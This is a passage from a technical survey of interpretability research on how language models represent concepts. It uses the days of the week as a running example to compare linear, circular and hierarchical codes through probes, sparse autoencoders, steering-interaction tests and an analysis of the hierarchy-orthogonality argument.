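The function must have mean zero and variance one, so the probe can't succeed by choosing a constant. Once it has found the best function f₁, it looks for the next best, f₂, which must be uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A penalty on rapid bends keeps the functions smooth. A second regression then finds the direction u along which each function moves the activations, which gives the estimated curve

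s(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + u₃f₃(z) + …

Modell tested this on Llama 2-7b with Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. Modell trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. A linear probe had already recovered release dates from the model's activations, which seemed to support the graded form of the linear hypothesis. The Manifold Probe found several other functions of the date that can be read linearly at layer 16, some more accurately than the date itself. Together, these functions approximately separate the decades. A linear probe for the date can therefore succeed even when the activations follow a curve that bends through several dimensions, as long as one direction through the curve tracks the date.

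Applied to the weekdays, this method would distinguish all four codes. Each function has an R², the share of its variation that the linear readout predicts. If the noise is independent of the day and has variance σ² in every direction, a function that accounts for variance λ along its direction has

R² = λ / (λ + σ²)

The table uses σ = 0.3 for the last column and no noise for the other two.

| Code | Accuracy of seven-way probe | Pairs of days a linear probe can separate from the rest | Readable functions of the day |
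|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 100% | 21 of 21 | Six with R² = 0.61 |
| Hierarchical | 100% | 21 of 21 | One with R² = 0.86, five with 0.61 |
| Circle | 100% | 7 of 21 | Two with R² = 0.85 |
| Graded line | 100% | 2 of 21 | One with R² = 0.98 |

The method assumes that the concept adds its own vector to the activation and that the concept's value is independent of everything else in the text. Release dates probably violate the second assumption, since disco songs cluster in the 1970s and a direction for disco would look like part of the time curve. Weekday prompts have the same problem if they mention picnics on Saturdays and meetings on Mondays. Using identical sentences for all seven days removes this correlation from the test data, but not from what the model learned in training.

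### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

The methods so far need a researcher to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It computes latents z = ReLU(W_e·h + b_e), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

|h − ĥ|² + λ·(penalty on active latents)

where ĥ is the activation rebuilt from the latents and λ now sets the weight of the penalty. If the result includes one latent that fires on Monday and another that fires on Tuesday, it is tempting to conclude that the network gives each day its own direction. But an autoencoder can produce the same latents from a circle.

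Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points spread evenly around a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent fired on one arc and the arcs together covered the circle, an arrangement called tiling. Adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly until there were dozens of them.

Extra latents help because they can lower the penalty. Suppose the penalty is the sum of the latents' values, and a point lies at distance 1 from the centre, halfway between two latent directions separated by an angle Δ. To rebuild the point exactly, the two latents must add up to 1/cos(Δ/2). That sum is 1.41 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. The possible saving depends on the penalty, so the number of latents doesn't show how many features the network has. In a toy experiment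 by Engels and colleagues, ten latents likewise spread around a circle, with no natural choice of directions.

However, Michaud and colleagues also found that when the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, extra latents stopped helping once there were about two per dimension, one for each end of an axis. This is probably because a latent with a fixed threshold covers a different arc at each radius. If it fires when the component along its direction exceeds 0.9, it covers 26° on either side at radius 1 and 63° at radius 2, but never fires at radius 0.5. The weekday ring in GPT-2 varies in radius, so the tiling of the toy circle may not carry over to real models.

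If tiling occurs, it could leave few latents for other features. Michaud and colleagues simulated an autoencoder with 100 million latents and a single common manifold, where adding latents to tile the manifold kept reducing the loss. Most of the latents went to the manifold, and the autoencoder found only about three million features. They left open whether real autoencoders behave this way.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the curve's subspace and works as a coordinate system. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve. In dilution, many latents cover overlapping stretches.

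One experiment used artificial data in 128 dimensions, built from 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Each data point was the sum of points from four of the shapes. The autoencoders trained on this data had 512 latents, and the number that could be active at once varied from 3 to 25. They captured the shapes best with about four active latents and less well with fewer or more, so the same circle could look like a coordinate system or a set of fragments depending on this setting.

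For a real model, they used layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of autoencoder on 500 million tokens, mostly with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. To measure capture, they selected latents one by one according to how much of a curve each explained. The variance explained levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the curve occupies, which is the pattern of dilution. On the weekday ring, individual latents favoured particular days, but the borders between their regions depended on the type of autoencoder. On a curve of years, some latents fired every ten years and others tracked the decade. In an example from Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a latent labelled as cold weather fires at one end of a temperature curve and one labelled as extreme heat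 fires at the other, so someone who saw only the labels might count two separate features.

### Tiles of a curve or children of a parent

Latents for single days could be tiles of a circle, or they could be the specific concepts of a hierarchy whose general concept is "day of the week". Which latents fire together might separate the two. Bhalla and colleagues measured this with an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It sets sᵢ to +1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fits the probability of each pattern as

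p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

Here the first sum runs over pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ accounts for the direct link between latents i and j, controlling for all the others. Latents that capture a curve together have positive couplings, while latents that shatter it have negative couplings because they exclude each other. Dilution produces couplings of both signs.

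In a comparison on colours, days and temperature, these couplings and a simpler measure, how often one latent fires when another does, both grouped the latents correctly. Angles between the latents' directions did not, which casts doubt on any search that clusters latents by direction, including the one in GPT-2. Using the couplings, the researchers also found a curve they hadn't been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

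The couplings could help distinguish latents that tile a curve from latents that are children of one parent, although Bhalla and colleagues did not use them for this. If the latents tile a curve, neighbouring tiles should overlap, so the coupling between Monday and Tuesday should be higher than the one between Monday and Thursday. If they are children of one parent, all pairs of siblings should exclude each other about equally, and each sibling should have a positive coupling with a latent for the parent.

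The comparison could fail in several ways:

- Few inputs lie between Monday and Tuesday, so the tiles of a weekday circle may never overlap. They would then exclude each other just as siblings do. Continuous concepts such as temperature are better suited to the test.
- The parent latent may be missing. If "weekend" and the refinement for Saturday are perpendicular vectors of length 1, two separate latents incur a penalty of 2, while one latent for their sum incurs 1.41. The autoencoder therefore has a reason to merge the parent into its children.
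- Neighbouring days often appear in the same sentence, and an activation may carry both. Their latents would then fire together because of the text, even if the days had perpendicular directions. The Ising model removes indirect links through other latents, but not a direct link of this kind.
- Under dilution, latents respond to several stretches of a curve at once, which blurs the couplings. Bhalla and colleagues consider the recovery of curves from existing autoencoders possible but unreliable for this reason.

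### Circles that come from word statistics

Karkada and colleagues showed that word statistics alone can produce a circle for calendar words. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* argued the same for networks that compress and reconstruct their input.

The weekdays show how little this requires. Let seven numbers record how prominent each day is in a passage, relative to its average, with equal variance for all days. Suppose the correlation between two days is ½ if they are neighbours, ¼ if they are two steps apart and ⅛ if they are three steps apart. A linear network must squeeze the seven numbers into three and then rebuild them with the smallest squared error. The best it can do is keep the three patterns with the most variance. Because the correlations depend only on distance around the week, these patterns are Fourier modes. The pattern in which all days rise together has variance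 2.75, and the cosine and sine that go round once a week have 1.29 each. Every remaining pattern has less than 0.5. Up to a rotation, the network therefore represents day k as

(0.38, 0.53·cos(2πk/7), 0.53·sin(2πk/7))

This is a ring in calendar order, offset from the origin, much like the cone that Engels and colleagues saw in GPT-2. Yet the network only copies its input, without adding days or computing which day follows Sunday, and each of the seven features it started with is one-dimensional.

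Researchers should therefore expect a ring in calendar order from the training text alone, and a fair test needs a baseline that reflects this. One option is to compare the ring at a middle layer with the ring in simple word embeddings trained on similar text. If both have the same share of power in each Fourier mode, the model may have inherited the shape without doing anything further with it. The comparison can't rule out that the model uses the ring, because a network may well compute with a shape it inherited. Mistral appears to do this with its weekday ring. When Engels and colleagues moved an activation to another position on the ring, the model's answer changed accordingly.

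## Testing whether steering effects add up

Adding μ(Tuesday) − μ(Monday) to a Monday activation moves it to where Tuesday activations normally lie. The model should then behave as if the day were Tuesday, whether the seven days lie on a circle, on a line or along perpendicular directions. A single successful steering vector therefore does not rule out any of the hypotheses. Combining two vectors, or adding the same vector several times, can be more informative because it moves the activation to places where the codes lead to different predictions. The figures for the ideal weekday codes are again calculated rather than measured.

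### Four runs and an interaction term

To test whether steering vectors a and b add up, a researcher runs the same prompt four times: without steering, with a, with b and with both. If Y is the outcome, the interaction term is

I = Y(both) − Y(a) − Y(b) + Y(neither)

Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design. The interaction is zero when adding both vectors changes Y by the sum of their separate effects. Each effect is measured against the unsteered run. Suppose Y is 1 without steering, 3 with a, 4 with b and 6 with both. The separate effects are 2 and 3, and the combined effect is 5, so the interaction is zero. Comparing 6 with 3 + 4 would wrongly suggest interference, because that sum counts the baseline of 1 twice.

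Testing three vectors takes eight runs, one for each on/off combination. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which varies prompts instead of activations, subtracts the baseline and the three separate effects from the result of the full combination and calls the remainder a three-way interaction. That remainder also contains any interactions between pairs, which must be subtracted too to isolate the three-way interaction.

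### Later activations, logits or probabilities

If the researcher adds both steering vectors at the same layer and position, the interaction there is zero by construction. Any interaction comes from later layers, and its size depends on where the researcher measures it.

In a later layer, Y is a whole activation, so I is a vector. The researcher should compute that vector before taking its length. Comparing the lengths of the shifts instead can give a false result, as *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) proves for a related problem. If two perpendicular shifts of length 1 add perfectly, their sum has length 1.41, which is longer than either shift alone even though nothing interacts. If the shifts point in nearly opposite directions, their sum is shorter than either, and the comparison can miss a real interaction.

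*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures each edit's effect on the logits and on a fixed panel of latents from a later layer. Latents are easier to interpret than raw activations, but they have thresholds. If a latent needs an input of 1 to turn on and two steering vectors each supply 0.6, it stays off when either vector is added alone and turns on when both are added. The latent then shows an interaction even though there is none in the activations.

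Probabilities cause the same difficulty more often. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and each vector raises the logit of the first by 2 relative to the second. The logit effects always add. The interactions in probability and log-probability depend on the starting point:

| Logit difference with neither, one, both | Probability with neither, one, both | I in logit difference | I in probability | I in log-probability |
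|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −2, 0 | 0.018, 0.119, 0.500 | 0 | +0.28 | −0.46 |
| −2, 0, 2 | 0.119, 0.500, 0.881 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 0.500, 0.881, 0.982 | 0 | −0.28 | −0.46 |

In the first row, one researcher could report that the vectors reinforce each other and another that they interfere, from the same four runs.

With a full vocabulary, a token's probability can fall while its logit rises. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified transformer in which every logit changes linearly with steering strength. They proved that the probability of most tokens still rises, peaks and then declines, because tokens whose logits grow faster take a growing share of the probability. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than those inside it. Their experiments on eleven language models supported the theory. A second steering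 vector could therefore make "Tuesday" less likely without interfering with the first.

The difference between two logits, such as "Tuesday" minus "Monday", is a better default because it avoids the softmax and cancels any constant added to all the logits. The researcher should also report how the interaction varies between prompts, since positive and negative interactions can average to zero.

### Normalisation and steering strength

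Logits can still show interactions unrelated to how the model represents concepts. Transformers normalise activations before most computations. One common method, RMSNorm, divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries, so a large addition in one direction shrinks the activation's components in other directions. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) derives this effect for RMSNorm and the older LayerNorm in video models.

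Suppose an activation has length 1, and vectors a and b are perpendicular to it and to each other. After rescaling to length 1, the component along b is

b / √(1 + a² + b²)

where a and b now stand for the vectors' lengths. If both lengths are 1, adding a reduces this component from 0.707 to 0.577, a loss of 18%. If both are 0.1, the loss is only 0.5%.

Steering strength should therefore be set relative to the activation, as in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), which defines it as a fraction of the activation's length. Otherwise, the same coefficient can produce different steering strengths at different layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports typical activation lengths of about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model. It used the same set of coefficients at both layers, which applied about 2.5 times as much force at layer 24,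 where the output became incoherent.

If the effects of very weak steering add up, this is evidence that the network is smooth, but not that its features are linear, because almost any smooth function is nearly linear over a short distance. Halving both steering strengths halves the separate effects but cuts their interaction to about a quarter or less. The most useful strengths are close to the distance between real concept values, such as the distance between two weekday centroids.

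### Overlap is not interaction

Two steering vectors can also interfere because they point in similar or opposite directions. *ORBIT* (2026) measured cosines of 0.46 between the vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone and −0.45 between those for a concise and an expert tone. If the vectors have length 1, adding both vectors in the first pair moves an activation by 1.46 along the casual direction, while adding both in the second pair moves it by only 0.55 along the concise direction. A linear readout still gives an interaction of zero, because the empathetic vector alone moves the activation by 0.46 along the casual direction. Testing for overlap requires measuring each vector's effect on the other concept, which is possible with the same four runs.

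Studies of combined steering often measure only whether all the desired traits appear. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), trait expression fell as more vectors were added, and with four traits most methods produced either none of the intended effect or its opposite. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) had more success combining vectors for language and conciseness, and concluded that addition works reliably when each attribute has the right layer and strength. The two results are compatible, since a poor combined score could come from overlap, excessive strength or a true interaction. A test of additivity should choose layers and strengths using the single vectors only, because tuning them until the combination works would select for settings where the effects add up.

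### Adding the same weekday step repeatedly

Steering steps for unrelated concepts add up under all four codes, so a test that distinguishes the codes has to combine two steps that change the same concept, here the day.

The simplest version starts at Monday and adds the Monday-to-Tuesday displacement n times:

h(n) = μ(Monday) + n·[μ(Tuesday) − μ(Monday)]

The table gives the day whose centroid best matches the result. For the circle, it also gives the angle from Monday and the distance from the centre.

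| Additions | Orthogonal | Hierarchical | Circle | Graded line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday (51°, 1.00) | Tuesday |
| 2 | Tuesday | Tuesday | Wednesday (81°, 1.58) | Wednesday |
| 3 | Tuesday | Tuesday | Wednesday (93°, 2.35) | Thursday |
| 5 | Tuesday | Tuesday | Wednesday (103°, 4.01) | Saturday |
| 10 | Tuesday | Tuesday | Wednesday (109°, 8.29) | Beyond Sunday |

In the orthogonal code, a second addition gives twice Tuesday's vector, minus Monday's. The result represents Tuesday more strongly but has no component along Wednesday's vector. On the graded line, each addition moves the activation one day further until it reaches the last day.

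Wednesday lies at 103° on the circle and Tuesday at 51°, so after two additions the activation is nearer to Wednesday. But the displacement always points in the same direction, 116° from Monday, while the circle curves away. The activation's angle can approach 116° but never exceed it, and Thursday is the nearest day only beyond 129°. Rescaling the activation to length 1 after each addition doesn't remove this limit. *Angular Steering* (2025) similarly states that vector addition can rotate activations of fixed length only by less than 180°. Reaching Thursday requires steps that change direction to follow the circle, as in steering along fitted curves.

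These predictions assume that later layers read the day from the angle and largely ignore the radius. *Spokes, not a Ring* provides some support for this in Llama-3.1-8B. It found that the region of low sensitivity around each weekday extends outwards from the ring like a spoke, so a longer vector at the same angle probably still represents the same day.

Two additions are often not enough for a clear result. On a perfect circle, the border between Tuesday and Wednesday is at 77°, only 4° short of the position predicted after two additions. If the gap between the two days were 59.8°, the widest that *Spokes, not a Ring* measured, the border would move to 81.3° and two additions would just fail to cross it. The researcher should therefore calculate the expected path from the measured centroids and include at least five additions.

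With a mixture of Fourier modes, the model can also stay at Tuesday even if a plot shows a perfect ring. Suppose later layers use all the modes equally, and the second and third modes split the remaining power evenly. The first mode then needs more than 97% of the power for two additions to reach Wednesday. At 81% or less, no number of additions is enough. Word statistics of the kind Karkada and colleagues described would give the first mode at most two thirds. If the model moves to Wednesday, either the code is close to a circle or later layers mainly use its leading plane.

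Repeated addition separates the graded line, the circle and the codes that stay at Tuesday, but it doesn't separate the orthogonal code from the hierarchical one. The day the model ranks second might separate those two. After one Friday-to-Saturday step, Saturday should rank first under both codes. Sunday should rank second under the hierarchical code, because the step also replaces "workday" with "weekend", whereas the other six days should tie under the orthogonal code.

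Some controls make the result easier to interpret:

- Adding μ(Wednesday) − μ(Monday) once should produce Wednesday under every code. If it doesn't, the layer or position is unsuitable, and a failure to reach Wednesday by repeated addition is uninformative.
- Random vectors of the same length as each total displacement show how much of the change comes from the size of the edit.
- Starting from each of the seven days reveals whether one unusual gap determines the result.
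- The prompt should ask for the day without requiring arithmetic. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers weekday sums with neurons that also add ordinary numbers. A sum could therefore make a circular code look graded if the model converts the days to numbers before answering.

### Interactions between the inputs of a task

The factorial method can also be applied to inputs. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) used prompts saying that a conference between months A and B lasts as long as one between month C and a fourth month, and the model had to name the fourth. They varied A, B and C independently. The answer is C + (B − A), wrapping from December to January, so January, March and May give July. Llama-3.1-8B had the answer among its top three tokens for 85.4% of prompts.

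They split the last token's activation into an overall mean, a separate effect for each month, three pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction. For example, the pairwise term for A and B is

h(A, B) = average activation for A and B − overall mean − effect of A − effect of B

In the middle layers, this term depended mainly on the difference B − A. Around layers 17 and 18, the three-way term grew sharply and became organised by the answer.

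Arora and colleagues then tested whether the model used these terms. Removing the A–B term reduced accuracy most at layers 15 to 17, while removing the three-way term sharply reduced it in later layers. The B–C and C–A terms were also organised by the differences between their months, but removing them had little effect. When the researchers kept only the mean and the three-way term after layer 17, the model gave better answers than it did unmodified. They found the same progression from pairwise to three-way terms in other models and for weekdays, hours and musical notes.

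These results show that the activation is not only a sum of separate contributions from the three months, but they don't rule out any of the hypotheses about how the model stores the answer. Across all 49 weekday sums, neither the starting day nor the offset alone predicts the answer, so the answer code appears entirely as an interaction between the two, whichever of the four codes the model uses.

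A smaller set of sums would be more informative. If the starting days run from Monday to Thursday and the offsets from zero to three, no sum goes past Sunday. On the graded line, the answer's position is then the starting day plus the offset, with no interaction. The interaction accounts for 52% of the answer's variance on the circle, 71% in the hierarchical code and 81% in the orthogonal code. In practice the activation may also contain the starting day and the offset, which would lower these shares. Arora and colleagues found that pairwise terms can arise merely because two words occur together, so a non-zero interaction is evidence against the graded line only if removing it also changes the answer.

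Their steering experiments also do not determine the shape of the code. They added the difference between the average vectors for two values of B − A, and the answer shifted accordingly, but moving from one known value to another this way works under every code. They also replaced the A–B term with one from prompts about clock hours and recovered much of the lost accuracy. This is evidence against a code that represents differences between months and differences between hours in unrelated directions.

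### Making features more nearly orthogonal

If overlap makes steering less precise, reducing the overlap should help. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tested this by inserting a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. They penalised overlap between the latents' directions, then adapted the rest of the model to work with the autoencoder.

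Their theory bounds the average error from changing one feature by an amount δ. The part of the bound that depends on the change grows with

δ² × (sum of squared cosines with all the other features)

The bound assumes that the model reads each feature with the same vector that writes it. As the "cat" and "happy" example showed, separate readout vectors can recover overlapping features perfectly, so overlap does not always cause errors.

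Miller and colleagues replaced one male first name with another in 3,960 maths problems by swapping the corresponding latents. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without one, while maths accuracy stayed about the same. Side effects, measured by the overlap between the original and altered text, improved less. The overlap rose from 0.763 without a penalty to 0.773 with the strongest, but fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker ones.

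The study gives reason to doubt that the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder are already isolated. It doesn't exclude any of the three hypotheses, because the researchers imposed the near-orthogonality and retrained the model around it. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that first names are an easy case, since changing a name doesn't affect the sum.

### Steering without recreating the natural state

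A steering vector can also produce the right answer without moving the activation to where it would normally be. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* using function vectors, which are made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task.

Shih and colleagues tested two tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. Each task had 64 test prompts in two versions, one with correct examples of the task and one with the same words but the answers shuffled, so that "dog" might be paired with the Spanish for "cat". They tried to make the model answer correctly on the shuffled version. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation with its activation in the correct version, at the chosen layer and every later layer.

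| Intervention at one layer | Share of reference effect, Qwen | Share of reference effect, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Function vector scaled to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change between the two prompts. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little positive effect or made the answer worse. In Qwen, three unrelated or differently constructed vectors worked at least as well as the function vector, producing 61% to 67% of the reference effect.

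For these two settings, the results rule out the explanation that the vector recreates the activation of the correct prompt at that layer. They do not determine the shape of the representation. When the vector is added repeatedly, the first few steps deserve more weight, because the tenth weekday step takes the activation far outside its usual range.

Shih and colleagues contrasted this with an edit that does change a state the model uses in its computation. They trained a model to track a hidden bit through a series of moves and write down its value after each one, then flipped the bit inside the activation without changing the written text. The model's next state followed the edited bit on 80% of items under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly.

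In this test, an interaction between the steering vector and the next move is evidence that the vector changed a real state. The effect of changing a state should depend on the move, whereas a vector that merely favours one answer should have the same effect whatever the move. Similarly, after an edit from Monday to Tuesday, a model should answer "Thursday" when asked which day is two days later and "Friday" when asked about three days later. These results would rule out a fixed bias towards one answer, but the hidden bit can't distinguish a line from a circle because it has only two values, and any two points fit both shapes.

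### Why some concepts are hard to steer

Failed steering might seem to count against the linear hypothesis more than successful steering counts for it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between the examples in each pair pointed in similar directions. It attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a single direction approximates poorly.

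The weekdays show why this doesn't establish a curve. Suppose we average the six steps from Monday to Sunday to get a vector for "one day later". On the graded line, every step has a cosine of 1 with the average. The mean cosine is 0.17 for both the circle and the orthogonal code. Poor agreement is therefore evidence against a single graded direction, but not against one direction per value. In the thesis, seven types of prompt also gave vectors with different directions but similar performance, so successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction either.

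In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) examined 38 datasets in six models. Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared distance between the two class means divided by the variation within the classes. The correlation was 0.76, and 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer. In artificial data with a known feature direction, the ratio correlated with how accurately the steering vector recovered that direction (0.91) but not with how much the features overlapped (−0.01). The artificial data assumed a linear feature, so this part of the study can't test the linear hypothesis against its rivals.

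*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no such relationship across 50 behaviours. The separation between positive and negative examples explained only 0.2% of the variation in steering success. The paper measured this separation without dividing it by the variation within each class, which may explain the disagreement.

A concept can also be linear even though steering it fails. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 groups of two-valued concepts and measured how directly each concept could be read with the model's output matrix. This measure predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. Some concepts were present in earlier layers but could not be read with the output matrix, and steering them had no effect until layer 22 in Gemma and layer 13 in OLMo. If steering fails at one layer, the concept may therefore still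 be represented by a direction or a curve.

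## Testing whether a hierarchy appears as right angles

Repeated steering barely separates the orthogonal code from the hierarchical one. Another test is whether the vector for a general concept is at right angles to the differences between that concept and its special cases, as the hierarchical hypothesis predicts. Park and colleagues derived this prediction and found the right angles in two language models. But right angles also appear for almost any set of vectors if the researcher computes the general vector by averaging the special ones. As before, the weekday figures are calculated rather than measured.

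### The argument for right angles

Park and colleagues start by requiring that adding the vector for "animal" to the model's last activation should not change the odds of "mammal" against "bird". Adding it also should not change any concept that can vary independently of "animal", such as the language of the text.

Let g(y) be the vector that the unembedding matrix assigns to token y, after whitening. The proof then takes four steps:

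1. Adding ℓ(animal) to the activation changes the logit of token y by ℓ(animal)·g(y). The odds between two animal words must not change, so this product is the same for every animal word. It is also the same for all other words, and a suitable choice of origin makes it zero for them.
2. The length of ℓ(animal) is still arbitrary. Park and colleagues choose it so that the product for animal words equals |ℓ(animal)|².
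3. The difference ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal) has one product with all birds, another with all other animals and zero with everything else. Adding it therefore changes the odds of birds against other animals, which is a choice within the category "animal".
4. Adding ℓ(animal) must not affect that choice. Under what Park and colleagues call a causal inner product, vectors for concepts that can change independently are perpendicular, so ℓ(animal)·(ℓ(bird) − ℓ(animal)) = 0.

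By the same reasoning, ℓ(animal) is perpendicular to ℓ(fish) − ℓ(bird), so steering from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal and leave the animal component unchanged. Successive refinements, such as the steps from "animal" to "mammal" and from "mammal" to "dog", are also perpendicular to each other.

### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts in WordNet that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. The words for "mammal" included the words for every kind of mammal. To estimate a concept's vector they used linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the concept's words have nearly the same value and lie far from other words:

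ℓ(w) = (u·m)u, with u ∝ C⁻¹m

Here m is the mean of the words' whitened vectors, C is their covariance and u has length 1. If the vectors vary equally in all directions, u points along m and ℓ(w) equals m.

The researchers first checked that such vectors exist. They fitted each vector to 70% of a concept's words and projected the remaining 30% onto it, on a scale where 1 is the predicted value. The held-out words landed near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors among the words, the held-out words also landed near 0. Words in a real category therefore share something that random words lack.

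In Gemma-2B, the cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to 0 across the noun hierarchy, so the two were nearly at right angles. Results were similar for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B. Without whitening, the vectors were no longer nearly at right angles.

They also calculated how steering with a parent contrast changes the logits. Adding a vector of length 1 from "plant" towards "animal" raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed those of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. In two other examples, the parent contrast changed by 9.8 and 14.4, and the child contrast by 0.38 and −0.15. The standard deviation across pairs of mammal and reptile words was 1.2, so the vector raises some reptile words relative to some mammal words by more than one logit and does the opposite for other pairs. No later layer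 processes the steered activation, so this test describes the unembedding matrix and doesn't show how the rest of the network uses a hierarchy.

Vectors in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly perpendicular by chance, so Park and colleagues added two controls. In one, they replaced the parent with a random concept, and the cosine moved far from zero. This is weak evidence, because subtracting an unrelated vector produces a negative cosine by itself. If the child and the random parent are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is −0.71.

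The other control used the shuffled vectors, so "mammal" was a random set of words inside a larger random set called "animal". The right angles remained. In an appendix, Park and colleagues show that for random vectors, the overlap between the two sets is enough to produce right angles. They then sampled 70% of the words separately for each concept, so that a parent's sample no longer contained all of its child's words. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones, and they concluded that the right angles reflect meaning.

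### Right angles among nonsense categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this geometry appears practically everywhere. Its experiments used Park and colleagues' code on categories that should not behave like a hierarchy. The paper is a longer version of the online post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*.

The critics first tested emotions. Joy and sadness are opposites, so they expected words for joy to have negative values along the sadness vector, but the values clustered around zero. This result is consistent with the theory, which predicts zero for every word that lacks an attribute, and "bliss" lacks sadness just as "toaster" does. However, it means the method cannot distinguish an opposite from an unrelated word.

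The critics' other two experiments are harder to dismiss. In the first, they made five categories of about 100 random words each, with "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine" in the same one, and found the same right angles. The categories also formed a simplex, the shape Park and colleagues had reported for kinds of animal. In the second, they replaced Gemma's trained unembedding matrix with random numbers and found the same geometry.

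The critics also give a proof for a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors perpendicular, whatever they were before. Suppose there are six tokens, a to f, and we call a, b and c "bleggs". Under Park and colleagues' rule for lengths, the vector for "blegg" is (a + b + c)/3. For a subcategory that contains only a, the vector is a itself, and

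(a + b + c)/3 · [a − (a + b + c)/3] = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0

The right angle follows for any grouping of the letters, so it cannot show that the model uses the grouping.

Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its token vectors perpendicular. For this case the critics argue from the fact that random directions in d dimensions have cosines of about 1/√d, or 0.02 for Gemma. That doesn't fully explain the result, since an unrelated parent and child would give −0.71, not zero. The explanation also requires the overlap between parent and child. A reader commenting on the critique similarly argues that the mammal words also go into the estimate of the animal vector, so the plot of the two could hardly have looked different.

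Park and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the critique. The closest thing to an answer is their control with separate 70% samples, which the critics did not run on their nonsense categories.

### Why averaging produces right angles

The overlap can be reduced to a few lines of algebra. Let c₁ to cₖ be any k vectors, and let the parent p be their mean. The differences between the children and the parent sum to zero:

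Σ(cᵢ − p) = Σcᵢ − kp = 0

and therefore

Σ(cᵢ − p)·p = 0

If a parent vector is the average of its children's vectors, the average inner product between the parent and the differences (each child minus the parent) is exactly zero for any vectors and any choice of inner product. The average is also zero if the inner products are taken between the same differences and any other fixed vector, such as the vector for "France". If the parent is a weighted average that gives larger children more weight, the inner products must be averaged with the same weights to get zero.

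If the children are perpendicular and have length 1, each difference cᵢ − p is perpendicular to the parent p, because cᵢ·p and |p|² are both 1/k. The cosine between a child and its parent is then 1/√k, which is 0.45 for five children. Since unrelated vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, k unrelated concepts will look almost like the children of one parent.

On the circle, the workday vector points towards Wednesday. Its angle with a day's refinement is 121° for Monday and Friday, 71° for Tuesday and Thursday, and 0° for Wednesday. The five inner products sum to zero, so their average alone would make the circle look like a perfect hierarchy. Reporting each day separately reveals the circle, but the orthogonal code still passes the test because all five of its angles are 90°.

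### Which studies the derivation covers

The derivation applies approximately to Park and colleagues' vectors, because their estimate is close to a mean. But the difference can matter, since the right angles in their results disappeared without whitening, while true means would have kept an average inner product of zero even then.

Drawing separate 70% samples removes the noise that parent and child share, but not the effect of averaging. The animal words still consist of words for mammals, birds and so on, so with enough words the mean for "animal" approaches the weighted mean of its children. The drop to −0.2 is also close to what random vectors would give. With plain means and separate samples, their expected cosine is −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter. Real words avoid most of this drop if the component they share is large compared with the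 sampling noise. The control is therefore good evidence of a shared component, but much weaker evidence that the refinements are perpendicular to it.

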